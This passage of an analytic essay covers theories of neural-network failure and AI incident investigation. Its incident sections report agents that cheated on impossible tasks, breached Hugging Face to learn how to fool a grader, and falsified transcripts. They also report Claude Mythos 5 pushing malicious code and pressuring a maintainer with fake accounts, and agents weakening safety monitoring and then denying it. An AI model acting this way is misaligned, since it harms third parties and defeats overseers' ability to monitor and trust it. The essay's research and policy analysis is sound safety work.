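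The features account has since held up on medical images. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on five datasets. Networks trained only on the altered images scored 59 per cent on tissue samples, where chance is 11 per cent, and 82 per cent on pneumonia, where chance is 50. Training networks to ignore the faint patterns lowered accuracy on ordinary tissue images from 89 to 76 per cent, but raised it on blurred or otherwise degraded ones from 25 to 46 per cent.

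Later work found limits to this account. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that networks trained without labels could hardly use non-robust features, and concluded that these features are shortcuts specific to one way of training. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), Crawford, Khanna and colleagues reproduced the 2019 result but also identified "adversarial bugs", which fool one network but not others of the same design. After small shifts, rotations and colour changes, ordinary adversarial images still fooled the network 95 per cent of the time, while images designed not to fool other networks returned to their correct label in 86 per cent of cases. Ilyas and colleagues had already conceded that such bugs exist, so the features account covers many adversarial examples but not all.

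### Interference inside the network

Neither account describes what happens inside the network. One candidate is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units by letting them share units. Each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity, and with too many concepts the directions cannot all be at right angles. If concept $j$ has direction $v_j$ and strength $a_j$, the network reads it as

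$$a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i).$$

Concepts that overlap with the target interfere with its reading. This interference stays small in normal images because few concepts are active at once, but an attacker can increase it by slightly activating many of them. If 50 concepts each overlap with the target by 0.1, raising each by 0.05 adds 0.005 per concept to the reading, or 0.25 in total.

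In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested this on very small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 units. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to fool, and training them to resist attacks reduced the superposition. In a full-size image network, they could test only the second effect and had to measure superposition indirectly. They also point out that superposition could explain the 2019 experiment, because the altered images would contain mixtures of useful patterns, so that experiment does not settle which account is right.

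In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues went further and calculated the best attack in advance. In small networks, they used the overlaps to work out how an attacker should alter each input, then ran a standard attack that did not use this calculation. The similarity between the predicted and actual alterations was 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. As the internal arrangements of two networks became more alike, the share of attacks on one that also worked on the other rose from 5 to 98 per cent. Attacks on larger image networks also showed the predicted structure, though most of those networks had an added narrow layer that forced concepts to overlap. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but is not the only possible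 cause.

A geometric explanation considers all the images that a network confidently assigns to one class. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, found that for small photographs described by 3,072 numbers, this set extends in about 3,060 independent directions, or dimensions, while natural images of a class vary in only 10 to 20. The network's "cat" region therefore fills so much of the space that almost any image lies close to it. They predicted that networks whose regions had fewer dimensions would be harder to fool, and this held across 18 networks. This is a correlation, so some other feature of the training could both reduce the dimensions and make the networks more robust. Even the most robust networks had regions of about 250 dimensions, and Salvatore and colleagues regard adversarial examples as unsolved after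 more than a decade.

These accounts are partly compatible, since the linear account describes how small changes add up and superposition describes where. In small networks, researchers can now predict the form of an attack before running it. They cannot yet use any of the accounts to build a large network that resists attacks as well as people do.

### Why language models give confident false answers

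A language model is a neural network trained first to continue text from a huge collection of writing and then to respond to users. It sometimes confidently states plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

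Errors in the training text are an obvious suspect, but Kalai and colleagues proved that models would make mistakes even if the text were perfect. They compared writing with an easier task, which is to sort statements into valid and false when half are valid. A language model can do this by accepting any statement to which it gives a high enough probability. They showed that, roughly,

$$\text{share of false output} \geq 2 \times \text{share of statements it sorts wrongly}.$$

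If the model would make errors on 10 per cent of statements when sorting valid from false, at least about 20 per cent of what it writes will be false. This result requires that false statements greatly outnumber valid ones, as they do for birthdays, where one date is right and the other 364 are wrong. The model must also be calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match the training text on average. The first stage of training tends to ensure this.

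True birthdays are hard to tell from false ones because they follow no pattern. A model can learn Einstein's from many documents, but it may see an obscure person's only once or not at all. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how much of a population a sample has missed by taking the share of the sample that appears exactly once. If 20 per cent of the birthday facts in the training text appear once, about 20 per cent of the facts a user might ask for are probably missing from it. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a model to be wrong about at least 20 per cent of birthdays after this first stage of training.

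Later training could teach a model to avoid such errors by answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1 per cent chance of being right raises the expected score. They examined ten influential tests, of which nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

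They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A guess that is right with probability $p$ then has an expected score of

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 0.9, a mistake costs nine points, and a model that is 60 per cent sure would lose three points on average by answering.

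OpenAI's web page on the same work, *Why language models hallucinate*, gives results for two of the company's models on a test of short factual questions. The last row shows what each model would score if every wrong answer lost one point.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Right minus wrong | −4 | −51 |

The older o4-mini ranks slightly higher when only right answers count, although it was wrong almost three times as often. Such a grading rule can therefore favour the less reliable model. The comparison does not show that grading caused the difference between the models, because they probably differed in many other ways.

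The argument appeared in *Nature* in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the *Nature* paper names two causes, missing knowledge and a reward for guessing, but does not separate them by experiment. To separate them, the later study compares questions about obscure but real facts with questions that have no answer. A model is about equally unable to answer either kind, but an honest answer looks different for each.

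Kalai and colleagues' proof does not depend on how a model is built, so it does not identify a mechanism inside the model that produces false answers. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed one in March 2025. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, they found patterns of activity that are on by default and make the model decline to answer. Other patterns respond to names the model knows, such as Michael Jordan, and switch the refusal off. The model did not know the name "Michael Batkin", and it declined to answer when the researchers asked which sport he played. When they artificially activated the patterns for known names, it answered that Batkin played chess. They suggested that the model can give false answers when it recognizes a name but does not know the fact in question.

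The two accounts are compatible. The statistical account explains why training produces a model that guesses, and the circuit evidence explains what determines whether it guesses about a particular name. Their predictions differ a little and could be tested together. The statistical account predicts that errors should be most common for facts that appear rarely in the training text, however famous the person, while the circuit account predicts that they should be most common for people whose names are familiar to the model but whose details are not.

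### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues gave several language models further training on programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also became toxic and behaved badly in response to questions unrelated to programming. This effect, called emergent misalignment, was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from China.

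Two comparisons narrowed down the cause. Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, so further training on code was not enough to cause it. Models trained on insecure code did not change either if the user in the training examples had requested it for teaching purposes. The code was still flawed, but the request gave an innocent reason for the flaws.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* describes the effect as narrow training wearing away a model's earlier safety training. Another possible explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and training on insecure code strengthens the unpleasant ones. The second explanation accounts better for the teaching comparison, because a helpful teacher and a saboteur might write the same flawed code.

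*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found direct evidence of such a character. It used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's internal activity into many simpler patterns, called features. The feature that most strongly pushed the original model towards misbehaviour responded to quotations from morally questionable characters and to prompts meant to get round a model's safety training by asking it to play someone else. The paper calls it the "toxic persona" feature.

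Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Training on harmful data strengthened features linked to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. When they raised single features in normal models, up to 62 per cent of answers were misaligned. Adjusting single features in misbehaving models returned the rate almost to normal. This is better evidence than a correlation because changing the features changed the behaviour in both directions.

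The full cause remains uncertain, because a feature that can produce misbehaviour when researchers raise it artificially may not be the only one at work after ordinary training. Vetter and colleagues also found that the harmful training weakened features linked to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. This partly supports the idea that safety training wears away, so both this loss and the stronger misbehaviour features may contribute. They searched a million web documents for text that matched the misbehaviour features and found recurring stories about villains and domination, which suggests that the features came from such stories. A stronger test would be to train a new model from scratch without these stories and see whether insecure code still had the same effect.

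The persona account predicts that other narrow training data will make a model misbehave broadly if the data suggests a malicious author, and that similar data with an innocent purpose will not. But nobody can yet calculate from the training examples how much a model will change, so researchers still have to train the model and test it, much as bridge engineers have to test each new deck shape in a wind tunnel.

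## AI incidents as a source of theory

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it flattered them, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and published a diagnosis in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

In the later stages of a chatbot's training, a program scores its answers and strengthens whatever scores well. The score combines several reward signals. OpenAI had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and thought this had weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check. Suppose the main signal rates an honest answer one point above a flattering one, while users rate the flattering answer two points higher. If user ratings make up a share $w$ of the total, the honest answer leads by

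$$(1-w) - 2w = 1 - 3w.$$

With a share of 20 per cent, the honest answer scores 0.4 higher than the flattering one, but with 40 per cent it scores 0.2 lower, so training rewards flattery.

OpenAI had all the training data and test results, but its diagnosis was tentative. It had also changed how the model used memory and added newer data, and it thought that changes that looked helpful individually might have been harmful in combination. To separate their effects, OpenAI would have had to train versions that each left out one change, and it published no such comparison.

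The diagnosis probably applies to other chatbots. Two years earlier, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) had found flattery in five AI assistants, and had found that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one. The incident therefore drew attention to a known explanation. It also involved an organizational decision, since OpenAI released the model even though some of its testers had felt that it was slightly off.

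### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit weaknesses in software. An agent is a language model that uses tools and works through many steps without a person directing each one. OpenAI meant these agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

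Two people from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They had more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' actions and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives this account of how the attack developed:

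1. An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the programs in the test were impossible to exploit in the required way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some found the message board.
2. Within hours they had a general method of producing the right answers. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that an automatic grader would check their transcripts and reject any answer they had not earned.
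3. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, so that they could fool it.

The agents were apparently wrong about the grader. METR believes OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could simply have submitted their answers.

This is a detailed account of the agents' stated reasons, which may not be what caused their behaviour. METR could not rerun the events with solvable tasks to see whether the cheating stopped, because OpenAI had deactivated the main model. That model accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved, and even OpenAI's own researchers could no longer use it. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why they took orders from one another, but the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training.

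The transcripts covered only agents that had used the message board, although OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000 and 35 per cent had impossible tasks, more than four-fifths of those 7,000 never joined the board. Some may have run out of time or never come across it. Comparing them with the agents that did join could show what else, besides an impossible task, led agents to join, just as comparing damaged and undamaged shuttle flights showed the effect of cold on O-rings.

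The transcripts were less reliable than physical evidence such as a broken axle, because agents had falsified part of the record in over 7 per cent of them, though only in small, obvious trials. There were too many transcripts for the investigators to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5 per cent of the agents, to analyse them. It often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes in a summary of the report that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans", a judgment that depends partly on the model's analysis.

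### Replaying the British incident

Later that month, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in its own tests. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off some of their safety filters. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that seven models made 122 attempts, ten of which included unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 runs by its model Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI found no resulting harm.

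Cyber Daily reports that these tasks, too, had no apparent solution, because AISI had set them up incorrectly. AISI thought this had pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. The testers had also not told the models to avoid manipulating people, because they had not realized that models trained to behave well needed that instruction.

Mythos 5 may also have mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August AISI did not know when the agent had understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed the scenario was fictional. Unlike METR, AISI could still run the model, so it built simulated copies of the test and changed the details.

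AISI (2026) found that telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on these experiments, adds that the model frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The model also often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated.

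These results are evidence that an honest mistake was not the main cause. They are not conclusive, because the people in the replays really were simulated, so a model that doubted the warning would have been right. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Anthropic studied the original transcripts separately and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". It had already examined four incidents in which other Claude models broke into real systems during tests they had been told were simulations, and had named biased reasoning and recklessness as recurring problems. These terms describe the behaviour well, but a mechanistic explanation would also have to identify the parts of the model that produce it.

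Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behaviour in models from other companies. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that this OpenAI model attacked more often than two of its predecessors. Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) describes milder misconduct in all five models that AISI tested in an earlier study.

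The cause is harder to generalize. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. If better training explains it, the newer models should behave just as well in a test they cannot recognize.

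### Agents that weakened their monitoring

OpenAI had less success explaining two cases it disclosed on 20 October 2026. According to ABC News, agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that the agents might just have been too persistent in their tasks, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

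Persistence could explain why the agents weakened the monitoring if the monitoring was in the way of the task, but it explains the denial less well. Researchers could test the idea by giving agents the same instructions with tasks that the monitoring does not obstruct. If agents still weakened it, persistence would be a poor explanation. Two cases from one company are also weak evidence about other models.

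### What replays can and cannot measure

If the model still exists, an investigator can run an exact copy of it hundreds of times, changing one factor at a time. The Comet's investigators had to use a different aircraft from the ones that crashed, and they could wear it out only once.

Replays still need large numbers. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of 43 runs, or 21 per cent, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 35 per cent. Suppose investigators want to know whether a change lowers the rate from $p_1$ to $p_2$. To have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting this by the usual statistical standard, they need roughly

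$$n = \frac{8\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

runs of each version. To detect a fall from 21 to 10.5 per cent, $n$ is about 190. A laboratory can manage that, but a failure that happens once in 10,000 runs would take a few hundred thousand.

Complete logs are useful only if someone can find the relevant part. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and a model reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This second search found no further incidents of similar or worse severity.

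Researchers also have little time to study each model. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that by early September, Anthropic had released a successor to Mythos 5 without giving it to AISI for testing. Researchers outside the companies usually cannot inspect a leading model's weights or training data, so they can vary its instructions but not trace what happens inside it.

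Steel also behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it. AISI's December 2026 report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* found that, in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment test. A model that behaves differently when it suspects a test can make every replay misleading, much as the overload in de Havilland's pressure tests made the tested cabin section a poor guide to the cabins in service.

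Perhaps the largest gap is that researchers have no agreed equivalent of stress or load for AI. Wöhler could say how far an axle bent and how many times. METR and AISI both think impossible tasks pushed agents towards misconduct, but neither can say how much pressure a given task creates or how much a given model can withstand.

A researcher could start by varying the share of impossible tasks, the time allowed and the wording of the rules, and plotting how often a model breaks the rules. The result would resemble a stress-life curve. If the curves for different models had the same shape, investigators could use an old incident to predict some of a new model's behavior. Otherwise, each curve would be useful only until its model was replaced.

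### An investigation body for AI

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board in a 2017 lecture, citing American accident agencies as a precedent. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) also uses aviation, healthcare and industry as examples because their formal reporting systems record near misses as well as accidents. It argues that investigators need an agent's activity logs, information about its tools, and access to the system and its documentation.

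METR's inquiry shows why voluntary access may not be enough. OpenAI set the dates, agreed on the questions, and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says that every important redaction was explained, and OpenAI twice invited the investigators back to see more data. But METR also acknowledges knowing, while drafting the report, that companies might stop inviting outsiders to investigate. A public body with a right to the evidence would not need an invitation. It could also require a company to preserve the model, which would have made it possible to replay the Hugging Face attack.

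A no-blame inquiry could shield a reckless company, but an AI investigation body could leave liability to the courts, as aviation investigators do. California sued OpenAI over the attack in November 2026, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made it foreseeable, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. A harder problem is that AI investigators would often have to do original research first, while aviation investigators can usually apply settled engineering. Many of the people able to do that research work for the companies under investigation.

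### What reporting laws collect

Most public records of AI incidents are a poor basis for developing theory. The AI Incident Database, open since 2020, and a similar OECD monitor rely mainly on news reports, which seldom include the transcript, the exact version of the model or the number of times the model did the same task without trouble. Like Marten's catalogue of boiler explosions, these records can show that failures vary and which kinds recur, but they rarely establish the cause.

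California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and sooner if lives are in immediate danger. The report must give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have 72 hours to report an incident and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation.

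These reports will help officials respond, but researchers will get little from them. California exempts the reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymized summaries, starting in 2027. A short description also gives researchers less detail than a transcript would, and the law does not require the reports to include how many similar runs went well.

SB 53 also sets a high threshold. It covers deaths and injuries from specified causes, and cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The flattering update would not have qualified. The law mostly excludes near misses and minor failures, which are the most useful for comparison because they are the most numerous.

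According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December 2026 that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Auditors may find weak controls before an incident, but the agreement is voluntary and concerns how companies manage risk rather than why models misbehave.

### Are the lessons mainly organizational?

Barkett, Graham and colleagues compare AI developers with the organizations behind *Challenger* and other disasters. Events in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack support this comparison. Agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May. On 26 June they gained administrator access to an internal software store, and on 4 July their heavy use of it caused an outage. OpenAI paused some tests, fixed the weakness and replaced the store, which erased the messages. It approved a restart on 7 July, and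 agents were communicating again the next day. These events resemble the O-ring record, but they do not prove that OpenAI had come to accept the danger, because METR did not investigate how much OpenAI's staff understood at each point.

Stricter isolation would probably have prevented both July incidents, regardless of the models' tendencies. AISI agrees that test environments must prevent harm even when models behave unexpectedly. But an organizational explanation does not account for the difference between models. If AISI's 122 runs included Mythos 5's 43, Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of 43 runs and the six other models together in one of 79. AISI ran all of these tests, so differences between the models probably explain at least part of the gap.

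### A failure that nobody could study

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people have to get the alignment of a dangerously capable AI right on the first critical try, because a failure would leave nobody alive to investigate it. On this view, a field that learns mainly from its accidents would not learn how to prevent this failure in time.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, replied that same year in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He accepted that there might be no second chance with such a system, but rejected the idea that people could learn nothing from earlier experiments and failures. The British replays partly support him, because AISI used a harmless incident to test an explanation for behaviour that could be much more dangerous in a stronger model.

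Engineers have often extrapolated in this way, with mixed results. Euler's formula works for columns far larger than any Euler tested. But in the bridge collapses that Sibly and Walker studied, a factor once too small to matter had become decisive. AI models' awareness of being tested could be such a factor. If it continues to grow, explanations based on today's incidents may fail for later models, and tests of those explanations may not reveal the failure.
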